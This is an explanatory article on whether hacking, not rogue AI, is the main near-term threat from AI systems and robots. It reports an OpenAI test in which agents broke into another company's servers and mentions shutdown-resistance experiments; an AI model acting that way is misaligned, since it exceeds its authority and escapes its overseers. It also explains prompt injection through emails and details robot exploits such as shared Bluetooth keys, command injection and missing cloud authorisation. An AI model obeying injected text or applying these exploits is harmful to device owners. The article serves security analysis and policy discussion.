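# Hacking as the near-term security threat to today's AI systems and robots

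## The claim and the machines it is about

AI models and robots are computer systems, and people attack them for much the same reasons they attack other computers: to steal data, extort money, spy, cause damage, or use someone else's machine for their own purposes. Some types of attack are new. Someone who takes over a humanoid robot controls a body that can hurt people, and an attacker may be able to steer an AI assistant by putting the right sentence in an email it processes. An older worry, better known from films, is that these machines will one day act against the people who built them, with no hacker involved.

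Some security researchers and journalists think the danger from today's AI and robots is that people will hack them, not that the machines will turn on us.

*Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, by Cerrudo and Apa (2017) of the Seattle security firm IOActive, gave the claim its popular form. It reported serious security flaws in robots from several makers. Skynet is the military AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and journalists took up the title's contrast between that threat and hacking. Inverse stated the claim in its headline, *Before Skynet, We Need to Worry About Robot Hackers*. In *Researchers' hack shows potential dangers of home and industrial robots*, Thubron of TechSpot contrasted the future killer robots that worried Elon Musk and 116 AI experts with machines already on sale that were easy to hack. Wilhelm was more cautious in *Those helpful robots you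 like are easily hacked, says cyber security firm*, asking TechRadar's readers to take seriously both hacking and the question of whether a robot could go rogue. He also guessed that IOActive was advertising its consulting services, a possibility to keep in mind with most research from security firms. These writers were arguing about which threat to worry about first, and none of them claimed that machines could never turn on people.

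The claim combines two statements that need different evidence. The first is that people who hack AI systems and robots do more harm, or are more likely to do harm soon, than AI systems that act without anyone's permission. Incident records can support or undermine this statement. The second is that hacking therefore deserves attention, money and regulation first. That conclusion also depends on how bad each outcome could become, how long protection takes to build, and whether the same protection works against both. Someone could agree that hacking is by far the more common problem in 2026 and still want most new research money to go to preventing AI systems from acting without permission, on the grounds that the work takes years and the harm might be irreversible.

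In its early coverage, Inverse also expected the first injury from a hacked robot to bring strict security regulation, and thought the abysmal security of connected devices would most likely not last. Security has remained poor, at least in the few products that researchers have since checked. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a retrospective by one of the 2017 researchers, describes tests on a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. None had the encryption, login checks or secure default settings that he and his colleague had recommended nine years before. Three robots tested by robot security professionals are not a survey of the market, but they show that products this weak still reach customers.

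In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Bruce Schneier (2021), a security technologist at Harvard, describes a threat in which the AI system is the hacker. Like the claim's early supporters, he sets aside the film plots, assuming no runaway self-improvement, intelligent androids or evil intent. He expects AI systems to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules and exploit them faster than people can respond, because somebody gave the system a goal and left the rules incomplete. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose training was supposed to stop it bumping into things. It ended up driving backwards because it had no bump sensors at the rear. The claim as usually worded does not cover such cases, since nobody hacked the vacuum cleaner and it did not turn on anyone.

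### A networked robot

Cerrudo and Apa call what a robot's buyer gets an "ecosystem": the physical machine, its operating system, its firmware (the built-in software that normally only the maker's updates replace), a phone app and the maker's internet services. The Chinese company Unitree Robotics makes the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1, which are good examples because security researchers have examined both.

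*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) lists the Go2's sensors as a camera, a voice module and a radar-based obstacle detector. A main processor handles higher-level decisions, such as where to walk, and a low-level motor controller turns them into joint movements.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1 has two onboard PCs running Linux, the operating system used on many ordinary servers. Separate onboard programs handle speech recognition, path planning and obstacle avoidance. They exchange data through middleware, software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, planners and motors. The G1's middleware is compatible with ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, a free toolkit that many robot makers use.

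Two more parts are outside the robot's body. The owner's phone app connects to the robot over Bluetooth at close range or over the internet. The vendor cloud, meaning the maker's servers, helps the phone and the robot find each other when they are on different networks. Data also flows when the owner has not asked for anything. The researchers who examined the G1 found persistent connections that sent the robot's state and sensor data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent.

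When the owner taps "walk forward" in the app, the phone sends the command to the robot, perhaps after the vendor cloud has set up the connection. A program on the onboard computer receives the command and publishes it as a message through the middleware. The planning software combines that message with the latest camera and radar data and sends out a direction and a speed. The motor controller converts these into signals for each motor and keeps correcting them as the joints move. The details vary between models, but each stage generally acts on whatever the previous stage sends. The motor signals don't show whether the owner or a stranger tapped the button, so if the check on the incoming command fails or doesn't exist, the later stages will carry out a stranger's order just as they would the owner's.

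### An AI assistant

An assistant is built around a model, a very large set of learned numbers (the model weights) that computes an output from an input, usually text from text. The company that offers the assistant supplies standing instructions, which set its role and limits, and the user supplies a request. The assistant may also work with documents, such as emails, web pages and files, and with tools, which connect it to other software, such as a mailbox, calendar, browser or command line. An assistant with tools is an AI agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, in pursuit of goals and with little to no human oversight.

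A user might ask an AI assistant, "Put the meetings from this morning's email in my calendar." The assistant's software combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one long text, and feeds it to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it outputs a structured request to open one. Ordinary software carries out that request and adds the emails to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a calendar entry, which the software saves. On the last pass, the model outputs a message telling the user the job is finished. A small task like this takes a few passes, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

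By the second pass, the input contains sentences from the company, the user and everyone who emailed that morning. The email senders have no authority to instruct the model, but their words reach it in the same stream of text as the user's. This allows prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an AI model processes so that it follows them instead of its user's.

What a successful attacker gains depends on how the owner has set the assistant up. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. They are discussing rogue AI, but these features matter equally for a hijacked assistant. An attacker could steal the owner's money through an assistant that can make payments, but would learn only the owner's appointments from one that can only read a calendar.

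Some newer robots combine the two designs by using a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written orders into movements. An attacker can try to hack such a robot through its network connections or the model's inputs.

All deployed AI systems and robots run on classical (ordinary digital) computers, from the G1's onboard PCs to the data-centre chips that run an assistant's model. The argument that only quantum machines could act for themselves is therefore about hardware that none of these systems uses.

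### The basic security terms

The lawnmower from the 2026 tests, a Hookii Neomow, had a maintenance service that let anyone connect without a password. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An *exploit* is a working method for using a vulnerability, in this case a way to connect to the service and take over. Whoever did so gained *root access*, which is full administrative control of a computer, including the one inside a robot. With root access, an intruder can usually read everything the machine stores, change its software and lock out its owner.

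A disclosed vulnerability may receive a *CVE number*, which identifies it in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The maker, customers and other researchers can then be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A count of CVE numbers is a poor measure of danger because it only counts disclosures. It can include flaws that have harmed no one and miss flaws that criminals are using but nobody has reported.

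The *attack surface* is every point where an outsider can send something into a system. On a robot, it includes the Bluetooth radio, the Wi-Fi connection, the phone app, the vendor cloud and the update mechanism. If an AI model acts on what the robot's camera and microphone pick up, it also includes printed signs and spoken sentences. An AI assistant's attack surface includes nearly every document a stranger can get it to read. If the assistant has access to email, anyone who knows the address can send it something to read.

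### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, attacks by AI

"AI hacking" can mean three different things, and people often count them together. In an attack *on* an AI system, a person breaks into an AI model or a robot, steals it, or tricks it into serving someone else. In an attack *with* AI, a person uses an AI model as a tool, and the target may be a hospital network with no AI in it. In an attack *by* an AI agent, the agent starts the attack while doing some other task, without anyone having chosen the victim or asked for a break-in.

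In the interview piece *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021), Schneier said he meant "AIs as the hacker," not hackers attacking AI systems. His longer study, quoted in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021), also distinguishes AI systems that people will use to hack us from AI systems that will themselves become hackers. At the time, he called the whole idea "super speculative." By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite AI companies' security analyses of criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in real cyber operations. In the summer of 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers.

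A total that combines attacks on AI systems, attacks with AI and attacks by AI agents doesn't support either side, because each kind bears on the claim differently. The claim is about attacks on AI systems. Attacks with AI are evidence that people have a powerful new tool, but they don't show whether AI systems themselves are easy to hack. Attacks by AI agents count against the claim, or at least against the word "not" in it.

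Sorting real cases takes some judgement, and a case can fall under two headings, because "on" describes the victim while "with" and "by" describe how the attack began. In the 2026 robot tests, the testers used CAI, an AI agent for security work from the company Alias Robotics. They gave it only a product name and access to each robot. Human operators guided it and stepped in when the tests reached the makers' cloud servers. Together, the operators and the agent found 38 vulnerabilities. If criminals worked the same way, the case would count as both an attack on robots and an attack with AI. The OpenAI case is harder to sort because people set up the test in which the agents were working. It belongs with attacks by AI agents because no person picked the company whose servers the agents entered.

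### Loss of control

The claim that "the machines will turn on us" is too vague to test. The nearest technical term is loss of control. Its most widely backed definition comes from Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments and international organisations. They define it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible."

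Loss of control is a lasting condition. An agent that deletes a folder without permission, or breaks into a server and keeps going until an engineer cuts its connection, may do serious damage, but people soon regain control. Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish loss of control from present-day cases in which AI systems behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. Unauthorised acts still matter as evidence of whether a lasting loss of control could occur.

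Loss of control would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, such as by evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and that tend to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them somewhere with the access and opportunity to do harm. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They also reported deep disagreement among experts, some of whom find the scenarios implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) is still cautious. It treats recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can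 cause full loss of control.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which is a real one. Engineers can stop an agent on one company's servers with little disruption. If an agent had copied itself across the cloud services that hospitals and banks depend on, engineers might be able to stop it only by shutting those services down, and that could count as loss of control even though they succeeded.

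The definition covers cases where people are hostile, and it does not require the machine to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* allows for humans who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and Bengio and colleagues allow for someone who designs or instructs an AI system to undermine control, possibly out of malice. That person could be a hacker, so the two dangers that the claim contrasts can occur in the same incident, with one causing the other.

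## Breaking into robots by radio, local network and vendor cloud

A robot takeover usually starts when the robot's software accepts a message from an unauthorized sender. An attacker nearby can send that message by radio, and one on the same local network can send it from a laptop. An attacker on another continent may be able to send it through the manufacturer's servers. The route affects how many robots one person can reach. A Bluetooth attacker has to be close to each robot, while a mistake in a vendor's cloud can expose every robot that connects to it.

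### Wi-Fi setup over Bluetooth

A new robot has to join its owner's Wi-Fi network, but it usually has no keyboard for typing the password. Many makers solve this with Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio standard that modern phones support. The owner's app finds the robot and sends it the network's name and password. During those few minutes, the robot has to accept instructions from a phone it has never connected to before. A careful maker requires owners to prove that the robot is in front of them, for example by pressing a button on it or typing in a code from its casing, and closes the setup channel once the robot is online.

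Unitree's robots had much weaker authentication. On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that gives an attacker within Bluetooth range root access to Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

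UniPwn depends on two mistakes. First, the robots encrypted their setup messages, but Unitree put the same keys in every robot's firmware, and a robot treated anyone who used those keys correctly as an authorised user. Second, the robot passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a system script that ran with root access, but didn't check them first, so an attacker could send commands in their place and the robot would run them. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), classes the second mistake as command injection.

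All of these robots contained the same key, so anyone who bought one, or got hold of its firmware, could extract the key and use it on all the others. After Makris posted the keys on X in July 2025, attackers no longer needed to buy a robot. Owners couldn't change the key themselves, because only new firmware from Unitree could replace it. According to the catalogue entry, Unitree derives the firmware of all its models from one codebase, MIT Cheetah, which helps explain why four quite different machines had the same flaw.

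Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only reboots the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead plant a hidden program that starts whenever the robot does, sends out its data and stops the owner from installing new firmware. Blocking new firmware would be the most serious of these for the owner, since the maker also uses it to repair the flaw. Makris was worried about Nottinghamshire Police in the United Kingdom, who had begun testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before going public but got no answer.

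They had trouble with Unitree too. They first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future."

By the following summer, Unitree was handling reports much better, but its robots still had serious flaws in the same place. On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two independent routes to root access on the computer that controls the robot's movement. CVE-2026-76639 exploits a flaw in one of the robot's chat programs from the local network, and CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth.

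In the Bluetooth attack, the robot accepted the opening exchange from any nearby device, without pairing. To go further, the attacker needed secret key material specific to that robot. Separate keys are a better design than one key for the whole product line, but Unitree's cloud would give the key material to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key material, the attacker could exploit a buffer overflow in the Wi-Fi setup program. This flaw lets more data be written to a part of the program's memory than it has room for, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can take control of the program.

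Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the UniBLEed flaws on four robots and that they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The official UniPwn entry lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable. An owner who updated a G1 EDU to fix UniPwn may therefore have installed 1.4.5, the first version vulnerable to UniBLEed.

#### Could one robot infect the next?

The researchers behind both exploits called them "wormable", meaning that an attacker could turn them into a worm, malicious software that spreads between devices without human help. An infected robot would have to carry out the whole attack by itself on another vulnerable robot within Bluetooth range, and the second robot would have to do the same to a third.

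Laflamme tested this with two G1 robots in one room. His test is decent evidence that one robot can infect another, but it can't show how far the infection would travel among robots that move about, run different firmware versions and are often switched off. The public evidence for UniPwn is thinner. Makris and Finisterre predicted that an infected robot could automatically compromise others nearby, but the demonstration they described to IEEE Spectrum was the reboot. In an assessment added to MITRE's entry ten days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a working demonstration existed, recorded no attacks and marked the flaw as not automatable. That rating is a reason for caution about the worm claim but doesn't refute it, because CISA didn't explain the rating there.

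In theory, UniPwn was the better basis for a worm, because an infected robot already had the key to every other robot and needed no internet connection. With UniBLEed, an infected robot would have had to fetch each new victim's key from Unitree's cloud, so Unitree could have interrupted the spread by changing its servers. Either worm would also need robots close together, as in a laboratory, warehouse or trade fair. On this evidence, an outbreak within a single fleet is plausible, but nobody has shown that an infection could cross a city.

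#### What Unitree has fixed

Unitree fixed the cloud part of UniBLEed in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Its servers now check that an account is linked to the robot before releasing the key, and Laflamme said this blocks the exact attack he demonstrated. An attacker would need the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* quotes his timeline, in which Unitree made the change within about two months of his report and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks.

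The flaws inside the robot took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could find no Unitree guidance confirming which firmware version fixed them. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on the small trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., reports that Laflamme has since said Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he hasn't checked the fix himself. The update probably protects a robot from UniBLEed, but the flawed setup program remains on any robot whose owner never installs it.

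Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. He told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Few buyers will do that, so most of the work of securing the robots falls to the maker.

### Messages on the local network

Someone who has the Wi-Fi password, or who has infected a laptop on the network, may be able to send messages straight to a robot's middleware. The robot's programs post messages under agreed topic names, such as one for walking commands, and every program that subscribes to a topic receives its messages. Engineers developed this arrangement for programs that belong together, on one machine or in one laboratory. ROS 2, the toolkit behind many robots, has security features that check who posted a message, but the robot's maker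 has to switch them on. Otherwise, a stranger's program can join the network and post a command just as the robot's own planning software would.

The Go2 had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-27509. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) reports that he and a fellow researcher found it two days after receiving a Go2 they had bought. The robot can run small programs written by its owner. On firmware version 1.1.7, the middleware let anyone on the network submit such a program without logging in, and the robot ran it with root access. In the demonstration, pressing a button on the robot's handheld controller triggered the program. This made the attack persistent, because the program could stay on the robot until somebody pressed the button.

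When the researchers reported the flaw, Unitree asked them to test it on newer firmware, version 1.1.11. Their first attack no longer worked because this version suppressed the middleware messages the attack relied on. The same day, they got in by altering the ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. The program that ran those actions still contained the same flaw, since Unitree had blocked the first route to the vulnerable code without fixing the code itself. The second route has its own identifier, CVE-2026-27510.

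Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and tightened its review of programs that users upload to its online marketplace. Laflamme expects the EDU version of the Go2 will probably keep the first flaw, because of "the nature and requirements of that offering." Buyers of this version want to send their own programs to the middleware, and restrictions that keep strangers out might also hinder them. A university that owns one therefore has to control who can join the robot's network.

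Confidential reports of flaws can also leak before a fix exists. In November 2025, while Unitree was still working on the problem, somebody passed the researchers' report outside the company without their consent, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X without realising that it was confidential. He removed the post after the pair contacted him, and they think he made an honest mistake. But for a short time anyone could read how to attack the robots. Unitree opened an official programme for reporting flaws later that month.

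A robot dog for soldiers and security teams might seem likely to have better protection than one for hobbyists. The Vision 60 from the American company Ghost Robotics gives little support for that. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, coordinated the disclosure of three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, describes each of them:

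- CVE-2026-12989: the administration page has no login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can open it, watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop.
- CVE-2026-12990: an attacker with a modified app can join while the real operator is connected, intercept the video and partly control the robot without the operator noticing.
- CVE-2026-12991: the robot and its controller don't verify each other's messages. An attacker on the local network can get between them, disconnect the operator and keep the operator from regaining control.

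The third flaw would matter most in an emergency, when the operator needs to stop the robot but can't.

All three attacks require access to the local network, so the Wi-Fi password is an important protection. *CVE-2025-41110* (2025), a notice INCIBE published in October 2025, describes how researchers found the credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and remote login inside the app in an older version of the software, 0.27.2. The credentials were encrypted, but INCIBE judged that an attacker could still use them to join the network and take full control of the robot. The attacker could also see all the robot's data, because its ROS 2 middleware ran without authentication by default. Another flaw, in an INCIBE advisory with the same title as the 2026 one, let an attacker send commands from a control station that impersonated the real one.

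INCIBE doesn't say whether the credentials are still in version 5.5.0. If they are, the local network offers little protection. Neither advisory lists a fix, and the 2026 one records no known exploitation of its three flaws. An army or police force that owns a Vision 60 would have to rely on keeping outsiders off the robot's network.

### The vendor cloud

Robots also send data out, and owners may not know how much. Mayoral-Vilches worked on the audit that found the G1 sending data to outside servers without consent. He told IEEE Spectrum that the servers were in China and that the data could include sound, images and measurements of the robot's surroundings. A related paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre, *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, reports transmissions every 300 seconds.

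The maker's own software sent the data, so this was not a break-in. Many connected products report their condition to the manufacturer, and "could potentially include" is weaker than a finding that Unitree recorded conversations. The concern is that a machine with cameras and microphones was sending data without its owner's agreement to a place where the owner couldn't inspect or delete it. In the passage of its September 2025 statement that IEEE Spectrum quotes, Unitree acknowledges "network-related issues" but says nothing specific about outgoing data. The security firm Recorded Future has since included the traffic in its summary of the G1's risks. Its *Hacking Embodied AI* recommends that companies treat a robot as a computer with cameras, radios and motors, and have a plan for working without their robots if they need to take a whole fleet offline.

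The connection to the maker's servers also carries commands to the robot. For each command, the servers have to check who is sending it (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to give that command to that particular robot (authorisation). A bank similarly uses a password to check who a customer is, and then has to make sure that they can only withdraw money from their own account. Unitree's cloud didn't do the authorisation check for the UniBLEed keys. It checked that the person asking had an account, but not which robot they owned.

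Shark's robot vacuums had the same weakness on a much larger scale. Each vacuum contains a digital certificate that identifies it to a messaging service that its maker, SharkNinja, runs on Amazon's cloud. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took one vacuum apart and copied its certificate. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), that certificate could be used to send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon data-centre region. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Rogerson (2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester, who called it a classic "authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

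The messages could include commands that the receiving vacuum would run with root access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 tried this only on vacuums he had bought himself, and got a live picture from the camera on one of them. The flaw also exposed stored maps of the home, which a burglar might want, and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum kept unencrypted. A hacker might want the password more, because it gives access to the network that the owner's computers use.

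He also watched one region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 devices on the network. Of these, 673,816, about 44%, gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, which gives an estimate of how many he might have been able to control. He didn't try to control any of the strangers' vacuums, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

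SharkNinja was slow to act. tokay0 reported the problem on 1 March 2026 and published it in mid-July, after the company had missed a date it had given him for the fix. He records the flaw as patched on 20 July, and SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" it. Owners didn't have to do anything, because the faulty permission was in the company's cloud. A maker can fix a cloud flaw for every customer at once, including people who never install updates, whereas a firmware flaw remains on each robot until its owner updates it.

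Earlier that year, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, made a similar discovery while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token meant to prove he owned his vacuum. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched and listened through them and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* gives the number as 6,700.

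Azdoufal reported the flaw through the technology site The Verge. DJI said it had already been working on a fix. Its updates initially left some problems, including a way to see the video without the security PIN. DJI later paid him a $30,000 reward but didn't make clear which discovery it was for. The case is alarming partly because he wasn't looking for a flaw. It also fits the argument about consumer robots in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) that AI tools now do work that once required a specialist.

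Nobody is known to have attacked people through the Shark or DJI flaws, but in May 2024 strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities, the Australian public broadcaster ABC reported that October. A lawyer in Minnesota saw in his app that somebody was using his vacuum's camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it began to move again and shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his family. A hijacked vacuum in Los Angeles chased a dog, and another in El Paso also shouted slurs.

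Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from other websites and tries them on a new one. If so, the login system worked as designed, and the attackers got in with owners' real passwords. The vacuum's camera was also protected by a four-digit PIN. Months before the attacks, researchers had shown publicly that only the app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot, so an attacker who avoided the normal app could skip it. The company and the researchers could both be right, since a stolen password would get an attacker into the account and the PIN flaw would then give access to the camera.

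A case from November 2026 shows that criminals can also use the type of flaw found in the Shark vacuums. GL.iNet makes travel routers and devices for controlling computers remotely. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the company discovered on 20 November that an attacker had installed malware on some of them through its cloud management service. A wrong setting let anyone who controlled one GL.iNet device send forged messages to any other whose hardware address they knew or guessed. GL.iNet corrected the setting and released firmware to remove the malware, but users warned that other backdoors might survive the company's recommended check. Although these devices were not robots, the vacuums relied on the same kind of messaging service and had a very similar permission mistake, so SharkNinja was probably lucky that a researcher found its flaw first.

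### How many flaws, and how many attacks

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis of data up to 16 November. An attacker could exploit the flaws in 897 of the 1,134 records assessed (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required the attacker to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some access to the device's software, such as an ordinary user account.

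The 79.1% figure combines flaws that an attacker could exploit from another country with flaws like those in the Vision 60, which require the attacker to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi. It also covers a lot of software that isn't in a robot. Of the 255 records that concern robots specifically, the group found 167, or 65.5%, that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. This result is more worrying because it means that many robots didn't even require a login.

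The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records, just under half, compared with 90% of those for AI software. These fixes protect only the robots whose owners have installed them. Some of the remaining 128 flaws may have fixes that nobody has confirmed. Laflamme, for example, hadn't checked Unitree's September firmware. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that robot makers fix flaws less reliably, or at least tell the public less about their fixes.

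These figures, like CVE counts, depend on how many researchers are looking and what they can afford to buy, and none of them measures how many attacks have occurred. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive robot that no researcher has examined may have no recorded vulnerabilities and still be less secure than Unitree's G1.

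CVE records also vary widely in how much danger they represent. The two INCIBE advisories produced six CVE numbers for a specialised robot. tokay0's discovery concerned hundreds of thousands of vacuums, but by his account SharkNinja questioned whether it should get a CVE number at all. If Ecovacs's explanation is right, the attacks on its robots needed only leaked passwords that customers had reused, and password reuse doesn't get a CVE number.

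The group behind the database judged that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a record of proven attacks. The security firm VicOne, which helped build the database, also sells protection for robots, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously. In a press release about a hacking contest, VicOne gave a far smaller number, "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines in 18 months. The two counts presumably cover different things, and the second still includes disclosures as well as attacks. The database is good evidence that attackers have opportunities to hack robots, but it doesn't show how often they do so, which limits its support for the claim that hacking is today's main danger.

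### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

European law may eventually produce a better record of attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for products with digital elements, a category that includes most connected robots. It also covers a maker's cloud services where the product needs them to perform one of its functions, so a robot vacuum company is responsible for security flaws in the servers its vacuums depend on.

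The reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products on sale before that date. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

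"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw without the owner's permission. UniPwn, UniBLEed and the Shark flaw, as researchers disclosed them, would not have met that test, but an attack like the one on GL.iNet's routers would if the maker sold the affected products in the EU. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so the public won't necessarily see them, but regulators should be able to tell which flaws have been used in attacks and which have only been discovered.

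The rules on design and updates apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. They must also provide free security updates throughout a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. A robot that shipped with UniPwn's shared key after that date would almost certainly break these rules. Robots already in people's homes are mostly exempt, because the design rules apply to older products only if the maker substantially modifies them. The regulation also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence, which could exclude a military version of a robot such as the Vision 60.

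## How a compromised robot becomes physically dangerous

An intruder with root access to a robot's computer can order the robot to move. Whether the movement is dangerous depends on the robot's protections, such as speed limits, fences and emergency stops, and on whether the intruder can disable them.

### Protections outside the main computer

Factories use fences to keep people out of a robot arm's reach, and a switch on the gate can stop the motors when somebody opens it. When a worker has to stand close to the arm, for example to program it, the arm moves slowly and stops if the worker lets go of a dead-man's switch. Anyone nearby can press an emergency stop button. Collaborative arms, which work next to people without a fence, rely more on limiting their force. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gives the maximum force and pressure they may apply to each part of the body.

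These protections work best against hackers when they don't depend on the computer that plans the arm's movements. Many industrial arms have a separate safety controller, which monitors signals such as the emergency stop and halts the motors if something is wrong. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes the safety controller in an arm made by the Swiss company ABB. That controller consists mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users can't reprogram, so an intruder on the main computer can't easily change its rules.

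A safety controller responds only to a short list of conditions. A robot arm can stay within every limit the controller enforces and still ruin a product, and a force that is harmless from a padded gripper may injure someone if the arm is holding a blade.

Makers have also moved some safety functions into software. On ABB's YuMi, a collaborative arm, operators switched between manual and automatic mode on a touchscreen instead of turning a key. An attacker who took over the touchscreen might be able to switch the arm to automatic mode while a worker beside it thought it was in manual. Quarta and colleagues inferred this risk from YuMi's software in 2017 because they had no YuMi to test.

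Owners also change the protections. The same researchers sent a survey to 50 robotics experts in universities and industry. Of the 20 who replied, 60% had customised their robots' safety measures and 76% had never had a professional security assessment. Twenty replies are too few to describe the industry, but they are a reason not to assume that every arm still has its original protections.

### From intrusion to motion in seven layers

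*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of research on humanoid security, sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers of a robot. The table lists the layers from the one people talk to down to the motors, with examples of defences for each.

| Layer | What it does | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Social interface | Handles speech, gestures and faces | Reject sounds that no human voice could make |
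| Application | Runs task scripts, apps and updates | Accept only digitally signed scripts and updates |
| Decision-making | Plans what the robot will do | Reject actions outside proven safety margins |
| Middleware | Carries messages between programs | Check which program sent each command |
| Data processing | Runs balance and other fast control loops | Check that nobody has altered the control settings |
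| Sensing and perception | Turns sensor signals into data | Compare sensors with one another |
| Physical | Contains the motors, power supply and structure | Run only signed firmware, and isolate power faults |

Suppose an intruder has used UniPwn, the Bluetooth exploit, to get root access to a Unitree G1. They could forge the owner's "walk forward" command at the application layer. The decision-making layer would then plan a route, and might stop the robot from walking into a person it had detected. The intruder could bypass that check by sending a movement message directly through the middleware.

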